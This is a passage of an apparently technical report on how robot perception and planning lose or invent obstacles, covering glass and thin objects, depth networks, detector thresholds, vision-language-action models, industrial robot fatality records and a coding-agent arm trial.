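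The software may also fill the hole before the map receives the image. Simple methods copy or average neighbouring distances, while neural networks make a more elaborate prediction. The pixels around the jar mostly show the back wall, so even a simple filter can create the same phantom clearance as the depth-completion network in the first section. RealSense presents hole-filling as useful for photography, where every pixel needs a distance, even a guessed one. A robot that uses filled images should record which pixels the software guessed, so that the map can leave the space behind those pixels unknown.

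### How later readings erase an obstacle

A map has to remove obstacles that are no longer there, or a person walking past would leave a trail of occupied cells. Most mapping software does this through ray clearing, in which each new reading lowers the occupancy probability of every cell the ray crossed before reaching a surface.

Ray clearing is hazardous around glass because it can erase real objects from the map. From the front, a stereo camera may detect a few points along the left and right edges of a glass jar. When the arm moves the camera to the side, those points appear in the middle of the glass, and the camera's rays pass through them to the wall, so the map clears them as empty space.

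With the numbers from the first section, three hits raise a cell's occupancy probability from 0.5 to 0.93. If a miss is equally strong, each ray through the glass multiplies the odds by 3/7, so three misses return the probability to 0.5 and a fourth lowers it to 0.3. Earlier hits give little protection, because maps usually cap the probability so that they can respond to change. From a cap of 0.97, five misses lower it to 0.32, which takes a third of a second at 15 images a second.

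The map now marks the erased cells as observed free space, so even a planner that avoids unknown space will route through them. Weaker clearing only delays the loss, and it keeps obstacles in the map longer after they have moved away. If each miss multiplies the odds by 2/3 instead, nine misses are enough to bring a cell at the cap below 0.5 probability. A better defence is to stop rays from clearing cells where the robot has reason to expect glass, but this requires a way to identify the glass.

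### Filters, coarse cells and the robot's own body

Software that cleans the image can remove thin objects that the sensor registered. A median filter replaces each distance with the middle value of its neighbourhood. In a window of 5 by 5 pixels, a straight cable two pixels wide covers only 10 of the 25 pixels, so the filter replaces it with the background. Averaging moves the cable. If software shrinks the image by averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, and a cable at 0.60 m fills half of a block while the wall at 0.85 m fills the other half, the block becomes a surface at 0.725 m, where there is nothing. RealSense recommends some smoothing of this kind, but warns against settings that remove real features.

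Coarse cells also lose thin objects when combined with ray clearing. At 1 m, a cell 2 cm wide spans 14 pixels in the example camera. A two-pixel cable stops two of every 14 rays across the cell, and the other 12 continue to the wall. If the software counts every ray separately, the misses outnumber the hits by six to one and the map clears the cell. Some packages avoid this by letting one hit outweigh all the misses from the same image. But a single noisy reading then creates a phantom obstacle, so engineers add a filter that deletes points with few neighbours. That filter may delete the cable too.

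Software that removes the floor or the table can also remove what lies on it. Wang and Kasaei kept only objects above the table so that the background and shadows would not clutter the map. Any such method needs a tolerance for depth noise. If it deletes everything within 2 cm of the table, it also deletes a knife lying flat or the fingers of a hand resting there.

The software must also remove the robot's own arm from the image, or the planner would treat it as an obstacle and the robot would not move. The software calculates where the arm should be from its joint angles and deletes the depth readings there, plus a margin around the arm because the joint angles and the image never match exactly. An arm moving at 1 m/s travels 5 cm in 50 milliseconds, so if the joint angles and the image are 50 milliseconds apart, the margin must be at least 5 cm. A hand 3 cm from the forearm then disappears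 from the map just when the arm is about to hit or trap it.

Engineers have a practical reason to make this margin generous. A margin that is too small leaves slivers of the arm in the map as phantom obstacles, and the robot keeps stopping, so the problem is obvious on the first day. The robot runs smoothly when the margin is too large, and engineers notice the problem only if they test the robot with an object close to the moving arm.

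### Old data and shifted cameras

A map that was correct when the software built it can be wrong by the time the arm moves. Wang and Kasaei describe a planned path that ran through a newly placed obstacle because the map was out of date. Their system replanned once it detected the obstacle. They also describe failures in which the gripper was too close to a moving obstacle before the system could respond.

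Remembering old readings helps when the arm blocks the camera, but if someone moves an object in the meantime, the map keeps a phantom obstacle at the old position and misses the object at the new one. Depth images can have a similar problem. RealSense describes a "persistence" option that keeps a pixel's last valid distance, either for a set time or indefinitely. If a worker in a black glove reaches over the bench and the sensor gets no return from the glove, the image can still show an empty bench.

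Calibration errors shift every object in the map. If a knock turns a camera by 1 degree, objects 1.5 m away shift sideways by about 26 mm (1.5 m × tan 1°). The map then shows free space where one side of each object really is, and an obstacle in the free space on the other side. An arm that should pass 2 cm from a post may hit it, even though the map shows the post with the right size and shape.

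RealSense's *Best Known Methods for Optimal Camera Performance over Lifetime* lists shipping, handling and harsh environments as possible causes of lost depth accuracy. The company's tuning guide recommends regular tests in which the camera faces a flat, textured wall. A well-calibrated camera should show an error below 0.1 pixels, and one with an error above about 0.2 pixels may need recalibration. This test checks only the alignment inside the camera, so a camera mounted on the robot with a bent bracket can still pass. An engineer can detect a bent bracket by having the gripper touch a point the camera has measured and comparing the gripper's position with that measurement.

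### The Robo3R trials

In *Robo3R*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how some of these losses affect a real robot arm. Robo3R is a neural network that reconstructs the scene from one or two colour images and the robot's joint angles, without a depth sensor. They trained it on four million synthetic images, some of glass objects with varied refraction and frosting. In the obstacle-avoidance trials, they gave the same planner, cuRobo, either Robo3R's output or depth readings from a RealSense D455.

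| Obstacles | Runs avoided with the depth camera | Runs avoided with Robo3R |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Transparent or reflective | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Thin | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Other reconstruction networks that the researchers tried did not produce successful obstacle avoidance at all.

With only five runs per condition, even a perfect score cannot establish that an arm is safe. A robot that fails 45% of the time would still succeed in all five runs about one time in 20. Yang and colleagues also do not describe the obstacles or say how the failed runs ended, so the trials do not give a collision rate.

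The difference between ordinary and difficult objects is more convincing because it also appeared in the grasping trials, which had 16 attempts per condition. With the depth camera, the robot grasped ordinary objects 12 times, transparent or reflective ones 7 times and small ones 6 times. With Robo3R, it grasped them 14, 10 and 11 times, respectively.

Robo3R also estimates the camera's position from the robot's appearance in the image, which removes the need for separate calibration. In the researchers' tests, the average position error was 16 mm, and only 44% of the estimates were within 1 cm. Where a depth camera might leave a gap in its image of a glass jar, Robo3R fills in a predicted surface. If that prediction is wrong, the planner still receives it in the same form as a correct one.

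## How neural networks invent or erase geometry

A depth network such as Robo3R fills the gaps that a depth camera would leave because its last layer outputs a full grid of distances, usually with no value for "unknown".

When an image fits several distances, training determines which distance the network outputs. Training software compares each prediction with a recorded distance and adjusts the network to reduce the average error. Suppose many patches in the training images look like the front of the glass jar on the shelf. In 60% of them the recorded distance is that of the glass, 0.60 m, and in 40% it is that of the wall behind, 0.85 m. If training minimises the squared error, which is the main term in *HDCNet* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025), the best single answer is the mean, 0.70 m, where there is no surface. If training minimises the absolute error, as in *Masked Depth Modeling for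 Spatial Perception* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the best answer is the median, 0.60 m, which is correct. If the percentages were reversed, the median would be 0.85 m and the output would miss the jar. In all three cases the network outputs only a distance, with no sign that the image was ambiguous.

### Filling holes in a depth image

Depth completion starts with more information than depth estimation from a photograph alone, because the sensor has measured some of the distances. Tan and colleagues' network, LingBot-Depth, takes a colour image and the matching depth image and divides both into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. During training, software hides 60–90% of the depth patches. It always hides completely blank patches, where the sensor returned nothing, usually hides partly blank ones, and picks the rest at random. The network must then predict the whole depth image from the complete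 colour image and the remaining depth patches. Blank patches cluster on glass, polished metal and bare walls, so this method trains the network more on these surfaces than random hiding would.

Training only helps if the network's output can be compared with correct distances. For real scenes, Tan and colleagues computed these distances by stereo matching and left out pixels where left-to-right and right-to-left matching disagreed. Stereo matching also works poorly on glass, so the network probably learns least from real images about the surfaces where it needs the most help. The simulated scenes, where every distance is known, have to make up for that.

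LingBot-Depth predicts every distance in its output, including those the sensor measured. Its final stage computes them from the colour patches, which by then also carry information from the depth patches. If the sensor returns nothing, the same network works as a monocular depth estimator. Its output has the same form, and nothing in it marks which distances were inferred from appearance alone.

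Completion clearly helps robots pick things up. Tan and colleagues used an arm with a multi-fingered hand, and Xie and colleagues used a Franka arm with a two-finger gripper.

| Study | Object | Grasps with sensor depth | Grasps with completed depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Steel cup | 13 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| | Transparent cup | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| | Toy car | 9 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
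| | Transparent storage box | Not graspable | 10 of 20 |
| Xie and colleagues | Seven bottles | 3 of 35 | 28 of 35 |
| | Reflective foam board and box | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

A difference of 17 against 13 could easily be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the combined result of the first three objects, 49 against 34 out of 60, and a very unlikely one for the result with the bottles. The gripper picked up the reflective box once in five attempts, with or without completion.

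These figures are a poor guide to collisions. A grasp requires only one good spot on an object already known to be there, and the robot can usually retry if it fails. To avoid collisions, the robot must correctly locate every surface along the arm's path, including those of objects it isn't trying to pick up.

### What completion gets wrong

*MIR-Depth* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) measured depth errors pixel by pixel on TransCG, a public collection of depth images of transparent objects. The sensors returned nothing for 19% of the pixels on those objects. The other 81% had readings, but these were off by 32 mm on average, often because the light had come from the background. Marking only the blank pixels would therefore miss most of the doubtful ones.

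MIR-Depth starts from an estimate, then compares candidate distances for each pixel, some spread across the workspace and others close to that estimate. It takes the sensor's reading into account but can override it. It estimated 92% of the blank pixels to within 2 cm of the true distance and corrected 90% of the readings that had been more than 2 cm off. It also changed 72% of existing readings by more than a millimetre but improved only 65%, so at least 7% of existing readings changed without becoming more accurate. For ReMake, an earlier network, that share was at least 31%.

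Networks that treat every reading as correct do worse on glass. BP-Net and PSD, both designed for opaque scenes, spread the background's distance across the transparent object in front of it. BP-Net corrected less than 1% of the large errors, and PSD corrected none.

The shape of an error matters as well as its size. In scenes that Fu and colleagues recorded with a camera on a robot's wrist, ReMake smoothed away thin container walls and merged neighbouring transparent objects. Merging two jars is mostly harmless because it closes a gap the arm could have used, but the arm can hit a rim that has been smoothed out of the depth image. When the researchers passed depth images from three other networks to a grasp planner, some of the proposed grasps would have driven the gripper into the table. They also show predicted grasps for MIR-Depth but do not report the number of physical attempts, so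 its benefit to a moving robot remains unmeasured.

Accuracy also falls sharply on unfamiliar data. MIR-Depth's average error was 6.8 mm on TransCG, the collection that supplied its training images. On four other collections, without retraining, the average error was 33, 36, 73 and 122 mm. The method of averaging differed slightly, but that hardly explains an increase of up to eighteen-fold. A safety margin based on the 6.8 mm error would be far too small where the average error is 122 mm.

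A design that scores better on a benchmark can perform worse on a robot. MIR-Depth without its last correction step scored slightly better than the full version on the TransCG benchmark, which supplies an outline of each transparent object. On the robot, where another network drew the outlines, the version without that step produced broken surfaces and sudden jumps in depth.

Depth completion is hardest to check where it is most useful. Tan and colleagues filmed an aquarium tunnel where the stereo camera they used for comparison failed almost completely. LingBot-Depth still produced smooth, plausible depth throughout, but there was no working reference to check whether it had placed the glass correctly.

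### One camera and unknown scale

Monocular depth estimation uses no measured distances, and a single image does not determine the scale of a scene. With the example camera's focal length of 700 pixels, a 10 cm cup at 0.5 m is 140 pixels tall (700 × 0.1 / 0.5), and so is a 20 cm jug at 1 m. The network has to infer distance from the usual appearance and size of such objects. Many networks output only relative depth, which requires a scale and an offset to convert to distance.

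Networks that output metres directly still get the scale wrong. *The 3D Mirage* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2025) reports results for three of them on real photographs of visual illusions. Between 49% and 66% of the pixels were within 25% of the true distance. Applying one scale and offset correction to the whole image raised the figure to about 94% for all three networks, so most of the error was in scale and offset rather than shape. But the correction was calculated from the true distances, which a robot doesn't have. General reconstruction networks also got the scale badly wrong in the Robo3R trials.

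A scale error is hard to notice because everything keeps its proper shape. If the scale is 10% too large, a post at 1 m appears at 1.10 m, and the map shows 10 cm of free space in front of it that doesn't exist. A few measured distances or an object of known size can reveal the error if it is the same across the image.

### When flat patterns become solid shapes

Scale corrections can't help if the network gets the shape wrong. The 3D Mirage benchmark tests this with 468 photographs of pavement art, murals and large advertisements that give a strong impression of depth on a smooth surface. The researchers outlined each illusion by hand, excluding any real objects or people standing on it. They then made four crops of each photograph, with the illusion filling at least 40% of each crop, giving 1,872 pairs of full and cropped views. A road that is flat in the full view should still be flat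 in the crop. In one example, a network got the full view right but produced large obstacles when given only the painted part.

The benchmark has no true distances, so its scores measure how much the predicted surface bends. The software first rescales the depth values inside the outlined region so that networks with different units can be compared. For three neighbouring pixels with values of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, the second difference is 1.00 − 2 × 1.01 + 1.02 = 0, as it should be on an even slope. If the middle value is 1.05, the result is −0.08, which indicates a bump.

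The Deviation Composite Score (DCS) measures the strength of these false shapes. For each pair i, the software adds up the strongest 10% of the bends in the full view and in the crop, and puts the two sums in a vector t_i. With N pairs and t̄ as the average vector:

DCS = ‖t̄‖ + (1/N) Σ ‖t_i‖

The Confusion Composite Score (CCS) measures how much the answer changes when the surroundings disappear. Here μ_i holds the average bend in each of the two views, leaving out the weakest 10%, and u = (1, −1)/√2 picks out the difference between them:

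CCS = |u · μ̄| + (1/N) Σ |u · μ_i|

As a check, the researchers edited the illusion out of an image, which lowered the DCS from 861 to about 54. All the existing networks they tested scored far above that baseline, from 460 for a small version of Depth Anything, a widely used family of depth networks, to 2,083 for DepthFM. The large version of Depth Anything V2 scored 995, which is worse on this test than its smaller predecessor.

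To reduce the effect, Nguyen and colleagues kept a frozen copy of Depth Anything V2 as a teacher and trained a second copy by adjusting about 4 million added parameters, 1.2% of the network's size. Training penalised bends in the predicted surface inside the outlined illusions and pulled that surface towards simple shapes fitted to its surroundings. It kept the second copy close to the teacher everywhere else. The DCS fell by 94% to 59 and the CCS by 87%, while accuracy in judging which of two points in an ordinary scene is nearer stayed at 96%.

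A low DCS is not enough to show that a network is safe, because a perfectly flat surface at the wrong distance scores zero. In one of the researchers' comparisons, retraining the network's whole encoder without their safeguards lowered the DCS to 28, better than their own method. But the retrained network picked the nearer of two points in ordinary scenes only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

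The retraining is also risky, because a network that learns to flatten patterned surfaces might flatten a real object lying on one. The researchers did not test potholes, kerbs or speed bumps. For a robot arm, the retraining might remove phantom obstacles but cause the network to miss a thin tool on a patterned bench.

Illusions matter indoors because a wrist camera close to a printed carton captures images much like the benchmark's crops. If the print looks like a solid shape, the robot may avoid an object that isn't there. If it looks like a hole, the predicted surface lies behind the real one, and the gripper can hit the carton in space the map shows as free. Stereo networks did well on comparable illusions because the print matches consistently between the two cameras.

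### Which surface counts as the depth of a window

Where a photograph shows a background through glass, the distance to the glass and the distance to the background can both be correct. *One Scene, Two Depths* (Xu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a test called MD-3k, built from 3,161 photographs of glass. Annotators marked two points in each photograph and recorded which point was nearer on the glass and which was nearer in the background. In 1,378 photographs the two answers conflict, so a single depth image can match only one of them.

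| Network | Order matches the glass | Order matches the background |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V1, large | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| DPT | 10.2% | 89.8% |
| Depth Anything V2, large, outdoor version | 36.2% | 63.8% |
| Depth Anything V2, large | 65.3% | 34.7% |
| Depth Pro | 67.6% | 32.4% |
| Depth Anything V2, large, indoor version | 69.6% | 30.4% |

The same networks were 95–99% accurate on the photographs where the two orders agree, so general inaccuracy doesn't explain the split. Xu and colleagues trace it to the training data. An ultrasonic sensor records the pane, while a laser scanner may record the wall behind it. In simulated scenes, the recorded depth depends on where the graphics software stops each ray. A network trained on a mixture of these learns an unintended preference for one surface or the other.

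Updating from V1 to V2 may therefore change whether a glass door appears in the robot's map, even though both versions pass the usual accuracy tests. V2 isn't reliable on glass either, as its ordering of the two test points matched the background in about a third of the conflicting cases. The test checks only this ordering, so it doesn't measure how large any distance error is.

The researchers also found that a network can encode a surface that is missing from its output. They replaced each pixel with the difference between its four neighbours and four times its own value, which leaves mainly edges. Given this image, V2's large version switched from mostly matching the glass to matching the background in 84% of the conflicting cases. Together, its outputs for the original and edge images got both orders right in 52% of those cases. But the switch hardly worked for some other networks, and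 deciding which output shows the glass requires labelled examples. The method therefore can't reliably identify the nearer surface, which is the one that matters for collision avoidance.

### Confidence scores and missed people

When a detector misses a worker, it outputs the same empty list of objects as it would for an empty cell. The network scores many candidate boxes between 0 and 1, and software discards those below a threshold. If a crouching worker's box scores between 0.35 and 0.55 from frame to frame, a threshold of 0.5 makes the worker flicker in and out, and a threshold of 0.6 removes them altogether. A threshold of 0.3 would keep the worker but also mistake more coat stands and shadows for people, and each false detection can stop the arm. One compromise is to use two thresholds, so that a score above 0.3 slows the arm and one above 0.5 stops it.

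Detectors tend to give unfamiliar objects low scores because training teaches them to ignore object types that were not labeled. Annotators draw boxes around objects from a fixed list of types, and everything else in the training images counts as background. A jig that exists in only one factory may get no box, or a box labeled as something it resembles.

People in unusual postures present the same problem. One collection that Nguyen and colleagues used to preserve their network's accuracy on ordinary streets contains 170 images with 345 upright pedestrians. A detector trained on such images would have learned little that helps it recognize a fitter lying under a conveyor. In Bricher and Müller's tests, body recognition failed in certain poses, so a miss rate measured on street scenes is a poor guide to the miss rate in a cell where people kneel or reach into machines.

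Partly hidden people get lower detection scores because less of the body is visible, and they can also be lost when software removes duplicate detections. Detectors often put several boxes on one person, so the software deletes the lower-scoring of two boxes when they overlap by more than a set amount, often half of their combined area. Suppose two workers have boxes of the same height, each 60 pixels wide, with one 15 pixels to the side of the other. The boxes share 45 of the 75 pixels they span, or 60%, so the software deletes one worker's box. The higher-scoring box that remains may belong to the person further from the arm, and the robot then measures its separation distance to the wrong person.

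Calibration means that scores match how often the detector is right. If 1,000 boxes have a score of 0.9, about 900 should contain a person, and if only 700 do, the detector is overconfident. A common fix is to divide the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. With a constant of 2, 0.90 becomes 0.75. This brings the scores closer to the detector's actual accuracy but leaves the boxes in the same order, so a worker whose box scored lower than a shadow's still ranks below it. Calibration also covers only the boxes that the detector produced. A perfectly calibrated detector can still miss one worker in ten, so engineers need to count misses separately, in images where they know someone is present.

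### Policies that leave out everything except the target

Some systems remove obstacles from the input on purpose. *SID* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that learns a task from only one or two demonstrations. In the first stage, the robot estimates the target's position and moves towards the nearest position from a demonstration. In the second, a network controls the grasp or other manipulation. This network receives only the points that a segmentation model identifies as the target or the gripper, along with the gripper's width and a code for the task.

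Leaving the background out of a network's input makes learning much easier, and it means that background changes, such as a new tablecloth, can't affect the network. Across six real tasks, SID, which takes this approach, succeeded about 90% of the time from unfamiliar starting positions, and clutter and disturbances lowered that by less than 10%.

The network also receives no data about the shelf's edge, the neighbouring jar or a worker's hand. The rule for the first stage ignores obstacles too, because it depends only on where the target is and where the demonstrations went. In the soup-can example, it would move the gripper towards the can even if a post stood in between. A separate map and planner would have to prevent the collision, and they would need the full depth image from before the segmentation model removes everything except the target.

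SID also has a confidence output, which Ma and colleagues trained to recognise unfamiliar views on examples in which they had shifted the target beyond the range of the demonstrations. In one version, a low value sends the robot back to the first stage. The value can fall when the gripper drifts away from the can, but a hand beside the can doesn't change it, because the input doesn't include the hand's points.

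### Movements through an obstacle the model has registered

A vision-language-action (VLA) model can output a movement through an obstacle even if it has perfect information about the scene. Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, use the term action hallucination for this and any other movement that breaks physical laws or the constraints of the surroundings. They assume the model receives the true state of the scene, so any failure must come from the part that generates the movement.

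Many VLAs generate movements by turning random numbers, or noise, into a trajectory step by step. Different noise gives different movements for the same scene, so one model can learn several ways of doing a task. Soh and Lim write this as a = π(s, z), where s is the state, z the noise and a the movement. In the usual designs, a small change in z produces only a small change in a.

Suppose the arm must reach the soup can behind the cereal box and can pass on the left or the right, but not over the top. One noise value, z_L, gives a route on the left, and another, z_R, gives one on the right. As z moves gradually from z_L to z_R, the route also shifts gradually from left to right, so for some values in between it runs through the box. Values close to those also give colliding routes, and since the noise can take any value, the probability of a collision is greater than zero. More training data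 can't reduce this probability to zero as long as the model keeps both routes and the generator stays smooth.

How large the probability is depends on the width of the gap and on how quickly the output changes with the noise. For M separate groups of safe movements and normally distributed noise, Soh and Lim prove the lower bound

H ≥ Σ [Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_i) + W/L) − p_i] − q

H is the probability of an unsafe movement, p_i is the probability of noise that leads to group i, and W is half the width of the gap. L is the most the movement can change per unit of noise, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and q allows for rare, extreme noise values where the limit L may not hold. For two equally likely routes, ignoring q, the bound simplifies to H ≥ 2Φ(W/L) − 1. If the gap is 20 cm wide, W is 0.1 m, and a generator whose output changes by at most 1 m per unit of noise collides at least 8% of the time.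 If the output can change by up to 10 m per unit, the minimum collision rate falls to 0.8%.

The proof is sound, but it applies to a given robot only if several assumptions hold. The safe movements must form separate groups. If the arm can also pass over the box, a continuous range of safe routes connects left to right, and the noise values in between need not produce a collision. With a floor-to-ceiling post, no such range exists. Soh and Lim also acknowledge that the safe choices for a single small step are often connected. The problem tends to return when a model generates a longer stretch of movement at once, as most VLAs do. Many robots carry out only the first part of that stretch before computing a new one, which gives them a chance to correct a bad start.

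The generator must also be smooth. Common diffusion and flow-matching designs are, but models that first make a discrete choice, for example by outputting a token for "left" or "right", are not. Soh and Lim recommend such a choice as a remedy, though the result then depends on whatever makes the choice. A model can also avoid the problem by dropping one of the routes. An arm that always passes on the left is safer than one that sometimes aims for the middle, provided that the left is free, although researchers usually count a dropped route as a defect.

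The evidence that this happens at a significant rate is still indirect. Soh and Lim tested small generators on artificial problems, such as choosing points in parallel safe strips with forbidden gaps between them. Unsafe outputs became more common with more strips, as the theory predicts. They did not measure L for a full-size VLA or count collisions on a robot, so the 8% above illustrates the formula and is not an estimate for any real system.

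They describe a second difficulty, which arises even when all the safe movements are connected. In contact tasks, the safe movements fill only a thin band among all possible ones. Their example is a grasp on a mug, which takes seven numbers to describe. Only two of them can vary freely, the angle around the mug and the height. The other five must all be nearly right, so if the tolerance is halved, the generator must concentrate its outputs 2⁵ = 32 times as densely to keep the same success rate. A gripper that must fit between a jar and the shelf wall is similarly constrained.

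If a VLA breaks the jar and it is unclear whether the model had detected it, an engineer can therefore feed the recorded images back into the model with 1,000 different noise values and plot the resulting paths. If most of them pass to the left or right of the jar and a few run through it, the model probably detected the jar and the generator is at fault. If the paths go straight through as though the shelf were empty, the model more likely missed the jar.

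## What has gone wrong on real robots

The best-documented death from a perception error involves a car, because self-driving test cars log their sensor data. Reports on factory accidents seldom mention any recording, and without saved images, an engineer can't replay the failure through a model.

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's logs in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 100 m away. The software then kept changing its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and "other". With each change it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly treated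 her as stationary while she was crossing the road. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking to prevent needless braking for false alarms. Braking during that second at the system's limit of 7 m/s² could have cut the car's speed of 19 m/s by up to 7 m/s. The car began to slow only 0.2 seconds before impact and hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking.

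### Deaths during repair and adjustment

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 robot-related deaths in the national register of fatal work injuries. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the person. Twenty-four of the case descriptions mention maintenance, and 17 of those specify the kind of work. In 12 of the 17, the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Maintenance appears in 42% of the cases up to 2004 and 73% of the later ones, but the register allowed much longer descriptions from 2011, which may account for part of the rise.

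The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, describes the same pattern in its manual for inspectors. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many accidents happened during programming, testing, adjustment or repair rather than normal running. In one of its examples, a worker cleaned the dirty reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The sensor began to work again, and the robot resumed its programmed path and struck the worker.

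Regulators' accident records include several restarts like this. OSHA's *Employee injured when palletizer actuates unexpectedly* describes a 1987 accident with a machine that stacked bags of sugar on pallets and had stopped because of a jam. A worker straightened a bag that had apparently been blocking a safety light beam, and the machine started up and crushed him. OSHA's *Employee killed when crushed by pallet lift* describes a 1996 accident in which a worker climbed into a soft-drink palletizer to clear a photoelectric cell. He used an opening that, unlike the gates, had no switch to stop the machine. The computer tried to reset its cycle, and the lift came down on him.

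In both accidents the light beam worked. Something blocked the beam, and the machine could move once the beam was clear again. But the beam covered only a thin line through a space large enough for a person.

A death at a water-bottling plant in Washington State in 2015 comes closer to a missed obstacle. eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) reproduces the state investigators' account. The vehicle, a driverless forklift, had sensors that stopped it when they detected a person or an object in its way. Torn plastic wrap often hung from the forks and set off the alarm. Investigators believe the worker bent or knelt under the raised forks to pull out a piece of it, which put him outside the area the sensors covered. Once the plastic was gone, the vehicle detected no obstacle and lowered the forks onto him. Nobody saw the accident, so his position is an inference.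 If this is right, the vehicle treated unknown space as free, with no neural network involved.

In other cases the person set off the sensor that starts the machine. OSHA's *Employee Killed When Caught in Palletizer* describes a forklift driver who reached into a machine in 1990 to straighten an empty pallet. He tripped the electric eye that makes the elevator rise, and the elevator pinned him against the frame. NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, reports that in 1999 a 23-year-old man's foot tripped a light sensor, which brought a robotic platform down on his head. At a fertiliser factory in Western Australia, a man got inside the fence around a robot arm that was still switched on. According to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Worker fatally injured by a robot palletiser* (2013), he accidentally activated a light sensor, and the arm trapped him against the steel rollers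 at its pick-up point. The fence had a gap that people could squeeze through without triggering any safety device.

A light sensor of this kind detects only that something has arrived. The machine's designers assumed it would always be a sack or a pallet, and relied on the fence to keep anything else out.

### What accident records leave out

Most entries don't contain enough detail to show whether a perception fault played a part. The 1996 entry doesn't explain why the photoelectric cell needed clearing. A longer CDC investigation, *Worker Dies After Being Crushed By A Soft Drink Palletizer Lift*, apparently covers the same death. It found that a small ball of cellophane had blocked the sensor and that the man had left the machine in automatic mode when he went in.

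Even an entry that mentions a sensor may not explain the sensor's role in the accident. U.S. Department of Labor (2016) describes the death of a 20-year-old woman at the car-parts maker Ajin USA in Alabama. She and three colleagues had entered a robot station to clear a sensor fault when the robot restarted and crushed her. The case ended with $1.3 million in penalties (U.S. Department of Labor, *Administrative law judge affirms citations*, 2023). The legal question was whether the employer had protected its workers, which a court can decide without finding out what caused the sensor fault.

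The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reproduces an OSHA entry from 2018. A 63-year-old employee adjusted a sensor inside a robot cell, asked the operator to restart the equipment, and watched two full cycles to check the repair. During the third, the employee stepped into one robot's area, and the arm came down on the employee's head. The entry doesn't explain why the employee stepped in or describe any safeguard that should have stopped the arm.

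Shizuoka Labour Bureau's list of fatal accidents, *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)* (2026), includes the death of a temporary worker on a welding line. In June 2025, the worker leaned in to check the equipment, and a transfer robot caught them against a welding jig. They died the following January. The entry doesn't mention sensors.

Robot accidents are hard to find in injury records. Layne had to search the descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless" because the injury codes have no separate category for robots, and 11 of the 41 descriptions did not give the type of robot. Searching OSHA's database for "robot" returns some irrelevant events. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* lists 20 events between January 2019 and February 2024, including a death from natural causes and a finger lost while taking a tyre off its rim. Typical titles are "Employee Is Killed When Crushed By Spot Welding Robot" and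 "Employee Incurs Concussion When Struck In Head By Robot". These titles don't show whether a camera missed the worker or the cell had no camera.

Entries also tend to record what the injured person did. In OSHA's *Employee crushed to death by activated robot*, a man adjusting a machine in 1994 was holding the robot's controls and "apparently activated the robot" as he bent over to check the settings. Investigators can often work out such an action from the scene, but to find a perception fault they would need the sensor data, the map and the planned path from the seconds before the accident.

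Larger studies have the same limits. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015–2022. The 54 accidents with stationary robots mostly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while the 23 with mobile robots mostly caused leg and foot fractures. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* examined 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. Both studies are useful for deciding where to put a fence or when to cut the power, but records of this kind can't show how often learned vision fails, because the deaths Layne studied mostly appeared to involve traditional industrial robots.

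### A coding agent that pushed harder

Accident records lack the logs that researchers keep when they test robots. In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent*, Talwar, Nijs and colleagues (2026) let a vision-language model, Qwen3.8-27B, control a UR3e arm by writing and running its own code. The arm had a camera on its wrist, and the model could use written instructions for similar tasks with other toys. The researchers ran nine tasks five times each, including stacking cups and putting blocks into a shape sorter. The arm completed 30 of the 45 trials without help: 20 of 25 with cups, 7 of 15 with the sorter and 3 of 5 with rings on a rod.

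In one trial, the agent had to put a cube through the square hole of a shape sorter, with about 1 mm to spare on each side. It mistook the rectangular hole for the square one and tried to insert the cube there with increasing force until the arm triggered a protective stop. It had measured the clearance in nine different ways but never checked whether it had the right hole. In this report's terms, the error was phantom clearance, because the agent perceived free space where there was solid plastic. The rising force was evidence of this error, but the agent treated it as an alignment problem.

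The arm made seven protective stops across the 45 trials, and the operator pressed the emergency stop once.

| Trial | What the agent got wrong | What the arm did |
|---|---|---|
| Cube, trial 4 | Took the rectangular hole for the square one | Pushed the cube with increasing force |
| Beam, trial 4 | Took the square hole for the rectangular one | Came down on the sorter with open jaws |
| Rings, trial 2 | Located the yellow ring instead of the white one | Pressed the rod into the table |
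| Prism, trials 1 and 3 | Took a standing prism for one lying on its side | Swung the gripper towards the arm in one trial (emergency stop) and into the table in the other |
| Prism, trial 4 | Left the jaws open | Came down on the sorter |
| Three cups, trial 5 | Left the jaws closed | Came down on a cup |
| Sorting cups, trial 5 | Did not allow for a cup it had just placed | Landed a fingertip on that cup |

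The agent misread the scene before four of the seven protective stops and before the emergency stop. Before the other three protective stops, it had lost track of its gripper or of what was next to it.

The software between the agent and the arm limited speed and gripping force. It was also meant to keep the gripper inside a permitted box, but it checked only a single point between the fingertips. When the agent turned the gripper sideways to grasp the prism, that point stayed inside the box while the rest of the gripper swung out of it. Checking the whole volume the gripper swept through could have rejected both movements, even though the agent was wrong about the prism.

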